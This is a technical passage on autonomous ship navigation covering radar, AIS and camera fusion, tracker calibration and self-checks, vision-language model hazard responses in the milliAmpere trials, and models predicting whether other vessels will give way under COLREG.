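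On a 0-to-100 scale for how well it finds targets and keeps their identities, this tracker scored 74.3 with radar alone but only 42.0 when a second working sensor was added. When the two researchers set the detection probability P_D to zero outside each sensor's coverage, the score with both sensors rose to 80.1, and a better model of false detections raised it to 81.4. They tested on only two recorded scenarios and chose the values to fit that vessel's sensors, so the size of the gain may not carry over. The same fault would arise on own ship if its radar lost half its range and the tracker still used the old coverage.

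A tracker can also treat a target's existence separately from its visibility, as in *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019). A boat that passes behind a ferry then keeps its track while it is hidden.

### Combining radar, AIS and camera

Suppose radar and AIS each give the target's position along one axis, with standard deviations of 40 and 20 metres, and the radar position lies 50 metres east of the AIS position. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each position x by the inverse of its variance:

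x = (x_R/σ_R² + x_A/σ_A²)/(1/σ_R² + 1/σ_A²)

1/σ² = 1/σ_R² + 1/σ_A²

AIS gets a weight of 0.8 and radar 0.2. The fused position is 10 metres east of the AIS position, and its standard deviation is 17.9 metres, smaller than that of either sensor.

In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) use this weighting, with a radar variance that grows with distance. They recorded 135 minutes of radar, AIS and camera data from a ship near Zhoushan in China and labelled 75,781 pairs of AIS and radar reports by hand. Their association method found 80 percent of the true pairs, and 83 percent of the pairs it made were correct. With matching on position alone, only 63 percent were correct. Adding speed and course improved the matching because neighbouring ships often move differently.

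The fused position's error, measured against a satellite logger on one ferry, was 20 percent lower than with AIS alone and 68 percent lower than with radar alone. It's unclear where the gain over AIS comes from, because the published constants give AIS more than 99.9 percent of the weight at any distance, which would make the fused position practically identical to the AIS position.

Matching camera images to tracks is harder because two ships in the same direction can be miles apart. Using direction alone, the software matched 32 percent of ships correctly. When it also estimated distance from how low a ship sat in the image, it matched 83 percent correctly overall, 97 percent in open water and 75 percent in narrow channels.

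The best sensor depends on distance. *Adaptive Entropy-Driven Sensor Selection in a Camera-LiDAR Particle Filter for Single-Vessel Tracking* (2026) describes trials in a Cyprus marina, where lidar tracked an inflatable boat more accurately at close range and a camera kept track of it further out. The tracker switched to whichever sensor would reduce its uncertainty most. Much of the data for such work comes from short range. The radar used for *USVTrack* (2025), a tracking dataset from inland waterways, reaches 200 metres. The ships in the crossing encounter would close that distance in under half a minute.

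### False and missing AIS

The formula for the fused variance has no term for disagreement between the radar and AIS positions. If a false AIS message put the target 500 metres from the radar position, the fused position would fall between the two, where there is no ship, and its standard deviation would still be 17.9 metres.

The tracker therefore has to test whether the two positions agree before it averages them. The difference between them should have a standard deviation of √(40² + 20²), or 45 metres. A gap of 50 metres is normal, but one of 500 metres is 11 standard deviations and should block the match. The limits used in practice may be much looser. In NavEYE the standard deviation for latitude is 0.005 degrees, about 560 metres, so two reports with the same speed and course could lie 0.9 nautical miles apart and still match.

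When the test fails, it is safer to keep both the radar and AIS tracks, because Rule 7 of COLREG requires a ship to assume that a risk of collision exists if there is any doubt. Other targets can help locate the fault. If only one vessel's AIS position disagrees with radar, the fault probably lies with that vessel. If all the AIS positions are off by the same amount in the same direction, the error is more likely to be in own ship's satellite position.

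Missing AIS data is more common and easier to handle. *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) combined AIS with two coastal radars in Italy over 7.5 hours. Some AIS records had gaps of minutes or hours. The tracker could follow ships that sent no AIS data, but could not identify them.

When Liu and colleagues cut off AIS in a simulation and switched straight to radar, the track jumped by 210 metres, which could look like a sudden manoeuvre. Blending the old track into the new one reduced the jump to 23 metres. But the original jump also shows how far the two sensors disagreed, so the tracker should record that disagreement before it smooths the track.

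### Calibration

These probabilities and variances are useful only if they are right. A system is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. If it gives each of 100 detections a 90 percent chance of being a vessel, about 90 of them should be vessels.

To measure this, engineers group predictions by stated probability and compare that probability with how often the predictions in each group were correct. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector gives 200 objects a 0.9 probability of being vessels, and 150 of them are. It gives another 800 objects a probability of 0.6, and 480 of them are vessels. The gaps are 0.15 and zero, so the weighted average is 0.03. This average is small even though the detector is badly overconfident in the cases where the ship would rely on it most. Averages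 can also hide differences in calibration between types of object, such as cargo ships and kayaks.

For positions, the equivalent measure is coverage: a 90 percent region around the estimate should contain the true position 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, engineers can take a set of cases with known positions and enlarge the regions until they cover 90 percent of them, a method known as conformal calibration. On video unrelated to shipping, *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports 89.5 percent coverage against a target of 90. The guarantee holds only while new data resemble the calibration data, so regions that fit clear days may be far too small in fog.

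Maritime research has focused more on accuracy than on whether estimated uncertainties match actual errors. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Larsen and Mathiassen report this comparison for their trackers.

### How a tracker checks itself

The target's true position is unknown at sea, but the tracker can use the same check as the steering filter and divide each prediction error by its expected size. The square of this ratio is the normalised innovation squared (NIS). For several coordinates, the NIS is the quantity d² from the association step. Its average should equal the number of measured coordinates.

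With two coordinates and 20 radar sweeps, which take about 50 seconds on the Trondheim radar, the average should lie between 1.2 and 3.0 in 95 percent of cases. A higher average means that the tracker underestimates its errors or that the target has started to turn. A lower average suggests that the tracker overestimates its errors. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) distinguishes this test, which can run during a voyage, from the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). NEES compares the track with the target's true position, so it needs a trial with a reference receiver on the target.

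Passing the normalized innovation squared (NIS) test is weak evidence that a filter is well tuned. In simulations for *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a filter with badly wrong settings had an average NIS of exactly 2, the correct value, because its errors cancelled in the average. The spread of the NIS values showed that the settings were wrong.

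*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a worse failure in a drone-tracking simulation. The tracker was heavily overconfident, with an average NEES of 23.29 where 4 was correct. Its average NIS was 0.55 where 3 was correct, which suggests the opposite problem, too much caution. The filter assumed a fixed height and constant velocity, and no adjustment of the measurement noise could fix that.

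Sensors that share an error can produce the same pattern. Radar and camera both measure direction relative to the bow, and both need own ship's compass to turn it into a position on the map. A compass error of one degree moves both positions by 140 metres at 4.4 nautical miles, in the same direction. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 40 metres across the line of sight, and the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.8:

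| | Formula | If the errors were independent | With ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the fused position | σ√((1 + ρ)/2) | 28 m | 38 m |
| Typical gap between the two sensors | σ√(2(1 − ρ)) | 57 m | 25 m |

A tracker that assumes its sensors' errors are independent reports an uncertainty of 28 metres when the real figure is 38. The sensors also agree more closely than they would if their errors were independent, so a check on their agreement makes the reported uncertainty look too large, and an automatic tuning routine might respond by shrinking the variance further.

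Only a source without the shared error can reveal it. For the compass, this could be the target's AIS position or a charted buoy. Satellite positioning is harder to check because interference can shift the receivers on both ships equally. If both shift 500 metres to the east, own ship adds the radar measurement to its own false position and gets the same false position that the target broadcasts. The collision estimate is still right, since it depends only on relative position, but own ship may be much closer to shallow water than the chart display shows. Comparing the radar outline of the coast, or the measured depth, with the chart would expose the shift.

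### Noise, ignorance and unfamiliar objects

Doubt about a target can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Measurement noise (aleatoric uncertainty) makes the target's radar position jump from sweep to sweep, and averaging more sweeps reduces the noise. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from a wrong assumption or too little training data. For example, a recognition network trained on few pictures of sailing boats at dusk will be unreliable on them, and correcting this takes more training data rather than more frames of the same boat. One way to estimate model uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their outputs differ.

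A typical recognition network can be confidently wrong about an object unlike anything in its training data, because it spreads its probability over a fixed list of classes. If the list contains only ships, boats and buoys, the network has to classify a floating container as one of them, and may well put 95 percent on "buoy". Low confidence is therefore an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar object. Measures of ignorance are better at flagging such objects but poor at ranking them. *Open-Set Semantic Uncertainty Aware Metric-Semantic Graph Matching* (2024), which deals with underwater mapping, points out that these measures are high for everything outside the training data, so a noise measure is needed to separate clear views from poor ones.

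Even ordinary ships can be unfamiliar to a detection network. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a network trained on general photographs scored 58 percent on a standard detection measure at sea, and 91 percent after further training on pictures of ships.

The digital twin of Isaku and colleagues warns of unfamiliar behaviour in the vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tests a camera monitor for unfamiliar scenes around it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, describes each frame in one sentence. A second model turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software compares this list with those for 1,000 normal frames. It raises an alert if even the closest match is too different.

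The monitor caught all ten artificial anomalies, such as ice sheets and a burning dock, and flagged about 4 of 100 normal frames. With only ten anomalies tested, the true detection rate could still be only about 70 percent. At one frame every one or two seconds, a 4 percent false-alarm rate means one or two false alerts a minute.

### Hazards that geometry misses

An alert alone doesn't determine what the ship should do, and most of Christensen and colleagues' study is about choosing a response. The right action can depend on what an object means. For example, a diver-down flag on a buoy is a small obstacle surrounded by open water, so a collision-avoidance system that uses only shapes and distances would steer the ship close by, over the divers. Such a system also couldn't distinguish a burning dock from any other stretch of shoreline.

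After an alert, conventional software in the Semantic Lookout system marks the water in a single camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water with some margin. It numbers them on the image, with 0 for holding position. A vision-language model then briefly describes the hazard and its implications and picks a number. The vessel follows that path at 1 knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears. If the model gives no valid answer, the vessel holds position. The model must also report its confidence, but this doesn't affect the choice, and the study doesn't test whether the reported confidence is calibrated.

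The researchers collected 40 harbour scenes with the milliAmpere, a 5-metre research ferry, with ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. The flags and people were real, while an image generator added the fires and signs to real pictures. The team tried 21 combinations of models and settings.

GPT-5 graded the descriptions from 0 to 1 against answers that people had written. It did so without being told which model had produced each description, though it may still have given higher scores to answers phrased like its own. GPT-5 with its longest reasoning scored highest, at 0.87, but took 59 seconds per answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. Many models scored above 0.95 on fires, but none exceeded 0.62 on diver flags, usually because they missed the flag or mistook it for an ordinary buoy. The alert monitor could fail in the same way, since it also depends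 on a model's description.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

To judge the chosen paths, the researchers had at least 11 people look at each scene and mark every path they found acceptable and the one they thought best. A path counted as acceptable if 60 percent of them marked it acceptable. The best setting, GPT-5 with brief reasoning and a majority vote over three answers, took about 16 seconds per answer.

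| | Acceptable, of 40 scenes | Among the best, of 40 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, majority of three | 27 | 19 |
| Always hold position | 18 | 15 |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 | 5 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the share of acceptable choices overlap, running from 52 to 80 percent for GPT-5 and from 31 to 60 percent for holding position. The comparison also slightly favors the model, because the researchers picked the best of 21 settings on the same 40 scenes. With diver flags, always going to starboard was acceptable in seven scenes out of ten and GPT-5's choice in six, though the starboard path was never among the best.

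Models that described hazards well did not necessarily choose good actions. GPT-4.1 was among the better models at describing hazards, but its results in all four kinds of scene matched those of a fixed rule of always holding position.

The team simulated the chosen paths for the ten fires. After a minute, GPT-5's choices had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, with results ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Keeping course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer. These distances are small, but a vessel at 1 knot covers only 31 metres in a minute.

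### The sea trial and the handover

The researchers then ran the system on the water five times, with a diver flag on a blue buoy. They triggered the alert by hand, so the trial did not test the monitor. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. That delay was acceptable for the milliAmpere, but a ship travelling at 10 knots would cover more than 150 metres in that time. In the run they describe in detail, the model recognised the flag and chose a path away from the buoy. The operator then took control from shore and brought the ferry safely to the dock.

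The researchers also used the same five runs to study handover. All five participants came from within the organisation. None had driven a vessel remotely before, and three had never driven a boat. The researchers asked them to imagine being responsible for ten ferries and to think aloud as they took over the one with the alert. All five understood the hazard at least partly and reached the dock without a collision.

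Their comments were less reassuring. Several couldn't tell whether the automation was steering or only making a suggestion. They found the model's explanation too long to read while they had to act. The camera picture and the map were on separate screens, so those who watched one missed information on the other, including how long ago the system had detected the hazard. They asked for the camera picture to show the hazard, the planned path and a safe corridor.

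Five people are enough to find problems like these. If several of them can't tell who is steering, the display needs work, whatever the exact share among trained operators. But the study had no comparison group without the model's explanation, so it can't show that the explanation helped. It also can't show that handovers are safe, because five successes in five attempts are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a failure rate as high as 45 percent. To bring that limit down to 1 percent, the researchers would need about 300 handovers without a failure, in more than one harbour and more than one kind of emergency.

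## How the ship predicts what other vessels will do

A tracker estimates a target vessel's current position and motion. To choose between holding course and turning, own ship's control system also needs a prediction of where the target will be in five or fifteen minutes. The target's future position depends on a decision the officer on its bridge may not have made yet, and prediction methods differ mainly in what they assume about that decision.

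### Extending the current course

The simplest method takes the target's position and velocity from the tracker and assumes that it will continue in a straight line at the same speed, as the formula for the closest point of approach (CPA) does. This method needs no records of past traffic and can predict as far ahead as the designer chooses. Some planners use it too. *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction* (Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 collision-avoidance algorithm by Johansen and colleagues, which assumes that every target keeps its course and speed.

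This usually works for a minute or so, because ships turn slowly. But if the target in the crossing encounter turns 40 degrees, two minutes later it will be more than 400 metres from its predicted position, an error larger than the computed closest approach of 260 metres. Autosit (2020), a research project on collision avoidance, described Kalman-filter predictions as having limited value over long periods for this reason, and proposed that autonomous ships try to infer other vessels' intentions instead.

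Straight-line prediction also fails when the target has to give way. It predicts a near miss until the target makes the turn that Rule 15 requires, so a planner that relied on it alone would manoeuvre while Rule 17 still requires own ship to hold its course.

### Assuming that everyone obeys the rules

A Danish group that includes Dittmann, who proposed the supervisor with navigator, engineer and captain roles, predicts manoeuvres from COLREG itself. It represents each vessel's behaviour as a finite automaton: a set of states, with events that move the vessel from one state to the next. For the target in the crossing encounter, a simple automaton could work like this:

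1. The target starts in the state "no risk" and follows its route.
2. The projected CPA falls below a limit while own ship is on the target's starboard side. The target enters the state "must give way".
3. The target makes a clear turn to starboard and enters the state "giving way".
4. The distance between the ships starts to grow. The target returns to "no risk" and resumes its route.

Own ship has a matching automaton, which enters "stand on" when the target enters "must give way". The software predicts by running both automata forward. The target can lawfully leave "must give way" only by turning to starboard, so the predicted path includes that turn. The output is a sequence of manoeuvres for the rest of the encounter. A separate model has to supply the time and size of the turn, because COLREG doesn't specify them.

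The group began with *Parallel Automaton Representation of Marine Crafts’ COLREGs-based Manoeuvering Behaviours* (2019). In *COLREGs based situation awareness for marine vessels*, it then coupled the automata of different vessels, one per vessel, and analysed how to avoid deadlocks. In a deadlock, no event can move the system to another state, as when two vessels each wait for the other to pass.

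In *Anticipation of ship behaviours in multi-vessel scenarios* (2022), Papageorgiou, Hansen and colleagues used nested automata, one to assess the situation and another to decide what to do. Engineers can test the two separately, and the same inputs always produce the same answer, which makes the software easier to approve. A "dual-view" assessment keeps encounters with many vessels manageable, and designers can use different models for the paths. They validated the method on scenarios from a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a ship's bridge.

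The automaton describes what vessels do when they follow the rules. If the target's officer has not noticed own ship, the automaton keeps predicting a turn that the target does not make, unless its designers have added a state for vessels that fail to act.

### What the rules leave open

Even a vessel that obeys COLREG can be hard to predict, because the rules deal with pairs of vessels. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, give the example of a ship that one vessel is overtaking while another crosses from starboard. The ship must hold its course for the overtaking vessel and turn for the crossing one. COLREG puts avoiding a collision above both duties but doesn't rank the two duties against each other.

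They also studied three ships that meet in a triangle, where each has to give way to one ship and stand on for the other. Each could choose among 41 paths, which makes 68,921 combinations. In 102 of these, no ship could comply better with the law by changing its own path alone. Many of the 102 probably differ only slightly, but assuming that every ship follows the law clearly isn't enough to predict a single outcome. In a November 2026 review of the field, Liu and colleagues list interpreting COLREG and translating it into algorithms among the continuing challenges.

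### Inferring whether the target will give way

A third approach treats the target's intention as unknown and estimates it from the target's movements. In the crossing encounter, suppose that 90 percent of vessels in the target's position give way. Among those that do, 30 percent have not yet visibly turned 10 minutes before the CPA, and 5 percent have not turned 6 minutes before it. A vessel that won't give way never turns. If the target is still on its old course, Bayes' rule gives

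P(won't give way | no turn) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9·q)

where q is the share of give-way vessels that have not yet turned. At 10 minutes, q is 0.3 and the probability is 0.27. At 6 minutes, q is 0.05 and it is 0.69.

Both calculations start from the prior of 0.1. Starting the second from the result of the first, and still using 0.05, would give 0.88. This would count the same evidence twice, because a vessel that has not turned at 6 minutes had not turned at 10 minutes either. The correct factor for updating from the first result is 0.05/0.3, the share of vessels still on course at 10 minutes that are still on course at 6.

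The result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability that the target gives way | Probability that it won't, no turn at 10 min | Probability that it won't, no turn at 6 min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The 0.69 figure also depends on how many officers act late. It would fall to 0.43 if 15 percent of give-way vessels had still not turned at 6 minutes.

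Own ship can't wait until it is nearly certain what the other vessel will do. Six minutes before the CPA, it has 2.1 minutes left to start its own turn if its steering is working normally, but only 0.7 minutes if it has the steering fault. *A COLREG-compliant ship collision alert system for stand-on vessels* (Du, Valdez Banda and colleagues, 2020) proposes an alert system for ships in this position.

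### The NTNU intention model

In many encounters, an autonomous ship needs to consider why another vessel might not give way. The other vessel's officer may hold course because he hasn't seen the autonomous ship, because he thinks there is still plenty of time, or because he considers 260 metres a safe distance. *Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022), by Rothmund, Tengesdal, Brekke and Johansen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), separates such explanations using a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a graph of variables, repeated for successive moments in time, in which a table links each variable to those it depends on.

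Some variables describe intentions: whether the officer means to comply with COLREG, what kind of encounter he thinks this is, whether he thinks he has priority, and what he considers a safe distance and ample time. Others are measurements, such as the CPA and the change of course since the encounter began. Logical rules state which intentions fit which behaviour. For a vessel that must give way, the version by Mahipala and colleagues has

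gives way correctly = evades correctly, or is changing course, or (TCPA > ample time and stands on correctly)

where TCPA is the time to the CPA. This version adds the target's next waypoint and nearby shallows or land. It runs as a loop:

1. The software calculates the measurements from the positions, courses and speeds of the vessels.
2. It enters them in the network, together with the statement that the observed behaviour fits the officer's intentions. This lowers the probability of every combination of intentions that the behaviour contradicts.
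3. It reads off the updated probabilities of the intentions.
4. It draws a handful of candidate paths for the target, one straight ahead and others that first veer to one side.
5. It calculates how well each path fits the intentions, and scales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

The network also has an intention called "unmodelled", with a prior of 1 percent, for behaviour that nothing else explains.

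### Where its starting probabilities come from

Mahipala and colleagues took their priors from 1,377 hand-checked encounters along the Norwegian coast between 2018 and 2021. The prior probability that an officer intends to comply with COLREG is 98 percent. The safe distance at the CPA has a mean of 808 metres and a standard deviation of 430 metres. These figures imply about an 8 percent chance that the target's officer would consider 260 metres safe and see no reason to turn.

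The prior for "ample time" looks wrong. Its mean is 2,527 seconds (42 minutes) before the CPA, but the researchers measured it from the start of each recorded encounter, so it reflects when the recording began, not when anyone acted. The crossing encounter starts 18.6 minutes before the CPA. Under this prior, an officer would have only about a 9 percent chance of thinking he still had ample time at that point, so the model would treat a target that was simply waiting as suspect. Measuring the time from the first clear turn to the CPA would avoid the problem.

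The researchers warn that their distributions are not universal, and that a safe distance depends on the size, speed and type of ship. The 2022 model adjusted its priors to the location and relative size of the ships.

### Tests on recorded encounters

In *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control*, Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues (2023) ran the original model on real encounters recorded through AIS. It could distinguish a ship that failed to give way from one that gave way in the wrong direction, and from an encounter in which the wrong ship gave way. It was weaker at recognising when an encounter had started. The model measures changes of course from that moment, so if it sets the start after the target has turned, it misses the turn and treats the target as holding its course.

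In 2025, Mahipala and colleagues replayed three encounters using a model that predicts ships' paths. In one, two ships met head-on and should both have turned to starboard, but one turned to port towards its next waypoint. After two minutes, the model assigned some probability to both collision avoidance and ordinary navigation. A minute later, after the turn to port, the probability of a collision-avoidance manoeuvre fell to zero, and the paths towards the waypoint got the highest scores. In a narrower channel, the model assigned zero probability to paths that led towards land.

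These replays show that the network responds sensibly, but they give little evidence of how often it is right. The researchers chose each waypoint by looking at the recorded track, so the model had information about the ship's future path. The encounters also came from the dataset that supplied the priors. With only three cases and no count of right and wrong predictions, the replays can't show whether events given a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. Mahipala and colleagues mention a stronger kind of test, in which Tengesdal and colleagues (2024) used the intention model in a collision-avoidance system during full-scale experiments in confined waters.

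### Radio agreements, fishing vessels and leisure craft

Officers sometimes settle an encounter by radio, and their agreement may differ from the rules. Suppose the target's officer calls the remote operations centre, and the operator agrees that own ship will slow down and let the target pass ahead. If nobody enters this into the software, both ships will hold their course and speed, because the rule-based automaton still predicts that the target will turn. The Bayesian calculation does better, since after a few minutes it will show that the target probably won't turn. But it can't show that the target's officer is waiting for own ship to slow down. The operator therefore has to enter the agreement both as a near-certain prediction about the target and as a new duty for own ship.

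Under Rule 18 of COLREG, a power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing, so if the target is fishing, own ship should turn instead of waiting for the target to turn. Suppose the camera leaves a 20 percent chance that the target is fishing, and a fishing vessel would certainly hold its course. With the earlier figures for all other vessels, the probability that the target is fishing rises to 0.40 if it has not turned 10 minutes before the CPA, and to 0.63 if it still has not turned at 6 minutes. The system should also consider the target's speed, since few vessels tow nets at 10 knots. A system that fixes the target's type at the start would wrongly conclude from the same evidence that an ordinary ship is breaking the rules.

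Leisure craft are even harder to predict. Only larger ships have to carry AIS, so priors from AIS encounters mainly describe those ships. A sailing yacht may also turn for reasons that have nothing to do with own ship. If it tacks to starboard to make progress against the wind, an intention model may classify this as giving way, and the yacht may tack back a few minutes later. *Towards adaptive trajectories for mixed autonomous and human-operated ships* (Pianini and Tomforde, 2024) describes the Kiel Fjord in Germany, where planned autonomous ferries will share the water with rowing boats, sailing boats, container ships and naval vessels. Vessels there move too differently for one set of priors to cover them all. A cruise liner, for example, may need kilometres to stop.

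### Choosing a manoeuvre against several predictions

A scenario-based planner considers several predictions instead of only the most probable one. It simulates each manoeuvre open to own ship against each likely manoeuvre by the target and weights the results by probability. *Risk-based Autonomous Maritime Collision Avoidance Considering Obstacle Intentions* (2020) combined inferred intentions with such a planner.

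Suppose the target has still not turned 6 minutes before the CPA. Own ship can hold its course or turn 60 degrees to starboard. The target may hold its course too, or may turn 40 degrees to starboard at that moment. Ignoring the time that the turns take, the closest approaches are:

| | Target holds its course (0.69) | Target turns now (0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Own ship holds its course | 0.14 nautical miles | 0.62 nautical miles |
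| Own ship turns to starboard | 0.83 nautical miles | 1.17 nautical miles |

Turning to starboard gives more room whatever the target does, so the exact probability hardly affects which manoeuvre is safer, though it does affect whether Rule 17 allows own ship to turn yet. If shallow water to starboard ruled out that turn, the choice would depend much more on whether the probability of 0.69 is right.

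The ship can also try to learn another vessel's intentions through its own manoeuvres. The planner in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) favours collision-free manoeuvres that will reveal which side the other vessel intends to pass on. A stand-on vessel has little freedom to do this.

### When the target reacts to own ship

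The target's officer is watching own ship and may change plans when own ship turns, a response this section has so far left out. In a separate study of collision avoidance, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues observe that path planners often neglect how surrounding vessels behave and that prediction models tend to ignore the interaction between ships.

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for small autonomous boats on Amsterdam's canals that combines prediction and planning in one calculation. The planner uses the map, its own boat's goal, and the other boat's position and velocity. It estimates the other boat's goal by extending that boat's current course, then generates 1,000 sequences of thruster commands for both boats over the next 10 seconds. It simulates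 the resulting paths and gives each pair a penalty score. Collisions add a large fixed penalty, and rule violations by either boat add a smaller one. Slow progress towards either boat's goal also raises the score.

The planner averages the sequences with weights

w ∝ exp(−(S − S_min)/λ)

where S_min is the lowest cost and λ sets how strongly the cheapest sequences dominate. At the initial λ of 15, a pair of paths that costs 100 more, the simulated penalty for breaking a rule in a single time step, gets about 1/800 of the weight. The boat carries out the first command for itself and repeats the whole calculation a tenth of a second later. The path that the planner has calculated for the other boat is its prediction.

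Random variations on the previous plan might never contain a stop to let the other boat pass, so the sequences the planner tries always include braking, going slowly, going fast and heading straight for the goal.

### Two autonomous ships predicting each other

In the simulations by Trevisan and colleagues, every boat ran the same planner, so each was predicting another machine. They compared the joint method, without any exchange of goals or plans, with a version that assumed the others would keep their course and speed:

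| | Head-on, 100 runs | Crossing, 100 runs | Four boats, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning: successful runs | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Joint planning: rule violations | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Straight-line prediction: successful runs | 92 | 98 | 42 |
| Straight-line prediction: rule violations | 48 | 11 | 112 |

With straight-line prediction, both boats turned left in a quarter of the head-on runs, though the rules require them to turn right. In crossings, the boat with the right of way tended to slow down, and the other then crossed ahead of it. Each boat had planned to resolve the whole encounter alone. Joint planning avoided this because both boats' calculations included a penalty for plans in which either boat broke the rules.

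The team then had two boats meet on a lake ten times head-on and ten times crossing. They had no collisions or rule violations, and the planner kept up its ten calculations a second on the onboard computers. With only twenty trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent (95 percent confidence limit). The boats were 90 centimetres long, moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and sent each other their positions and speeds over Wi-Fi.

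A cargo ship would need a much longer prediction horizon. In 10 seconds at 10 knots it covers about 50 metres, while own ship needs 3.9 minutes for its avoidance manoeuvre. Designers could use longer time steps, since a ship's motion changes slowly. Extra vessels also increase computing time. With 2,000 samples, a calculation took 81 milliseconds for two boats but 212 for five, which is too long to repeat ten times a second.

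The assumption that all vessels minimise the same cost is harder to remove. Autonomous ships from different manufacturers may give different weights to delay, safe distance and comfort, and a crewed ship has no cost function to look up. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a simulated boat met a human-piloted vessel that disregarded the rules. The boat stopped until the vessel had passed, but a large ship can't stop so quickly.

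### Planning as a game

Game theory allows vessels to have different goals. Lercher and colleagues give each vessel a finite set of possible paths and a ranked list of goals. Avoiding collisions comes first, then the duties to give way and stand on, then any private goals, such as a short route. The planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of paths in which no vessel can do better by changing only its own path. In the triangle of three ships, all three turn to starboard. Each fails to stand on for one of the others, because any path that met this duty would have made it give way less well.

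When the ships in the triangle also had the private goal of reaching their destinations by short routes, the number of equilibria fell from 102 to 17, all of which were among the original 102. Knowing a ship's private goals can therefore narrow a prediction without adding unlawful outcomes.

The researchers simulated seven encounters with two to four vessels. The vessels have to communicate to agree on one equilibrium. In one protocol, each vessel broadcasts a list of every equilibrium it considers possible, and they choose the best one that appears on every list. In the four encounters where the researchers compared protocols, this took 22 to 271 messages. In another protocol, the vessels pass a joint plan from ship to ship, and each improves its own part. This took about 11 to 18 messages on average, but the vessels sometimes settled on a worse plan.

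The team also tested whether an observer could identify a vessel that ignored its duties and headed straight for its goal at full speed. The method identified it in three of four cases. In the fourth, the vessel had the right to hold its course, so it broke no rule.

This method is far from ready for use on a ship's bridge. Each vessel commits to a complete path before the encounter begins and can't revise it if another vessel does something unexpected. The software found the equilibria by checking every combination of paths. There were up to 164,934 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of vessels.

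### The case against relying on prediction

In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) doubt that autonomous ships can always rely on predictions of what other vessels will do. They argue that engineers can model obstacles, weather and visibility for the control software, but nobody can be sure how the person steering another ship will act in a complicated encounter. The software may be able to predict a probable outcome, but basing a decision on that prediction may still be unacceptably risky. They expect that autonomous ships will often need a human operator to limit risk and liability until the rules are better suited to automation or ships exchange more information.

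Probabilistic prediction partly answers this argument. Own ship needs no exact prediction of what the target's officer will do if one manoeuvre is safe for everything he might reasonably do, as in the open-water crossing. The argument is stronger in the complex situations that Rødseth and colleagues had in mind, with several vessels and little room, where every available manoeuvre may be dangerous under some plausible behaviour. The choice of manoeuvre then depends on the probabilities being accurate, and the published tests of intention models don't show that they are.

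Even if 98 percent of officers comply, a ship that depends on the other vessel to act in ten encounters a day will meet an officer who doesn't comply about every five days. Most of these encounters will end safely because the ship can still move away, but a planner that assumed every officer would comply would have no manoeuvre prepared for them.

A remote operator would not necessarily predict another ship's movements better than software, since neither can directly know what the other officer intends. The operator's advantage is that he can call the other ship and ask, recognise an unusual situation, and take responsibility for the decision.

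### Exchanging routes

If ships sent each other their planned routes, own ship would have less to infer. Mahipala and colleagues assume that the target's next waypoint is available to their model, and name route exchange as one way to get it. In the head-on replay, the waypoint explained why a ship would turn the wrong way. Simulations by Trevisan and colleagues suggest that sharing such information helps most in tight spaces. When four boats shared their goals on the narrow Herengracht, their average travel time was 40.5 seconds, compared with 56.1 without sharing. On the wider Prinsengracht, sharing goals made almost no difference.

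The data link limits what ships can share. Pianini and Tomforde give ranges between ships of about 100 metres for Wi-Fi and 250 metres for mobile networks. Beyond a kilometre, they expect a long-range radio link that carries only tens to hundreds of bits per second. Ships in the crossing encounter close a kilometre in a little over two minutes, so only a long-range link would give enough warning. A route is small enough to send over such a link, since ten waypoints with times take about 1,000 bits, or 10 seconds at 100 bits per second.

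But a planned route shows where a ship intends to go if nothing gets in its way, and the target's original route in the crossing encounter leads straight to the near miss. Sharing routes would help here only if ships also sent their avoidance manoeuvres and updated them whenever they changed. Pianini and Tomforde also point out that people can always override an autonomous ship's automation, so even an autonomous ship may not follow the plan it has announced. Older vessels and small boats may send nothing.

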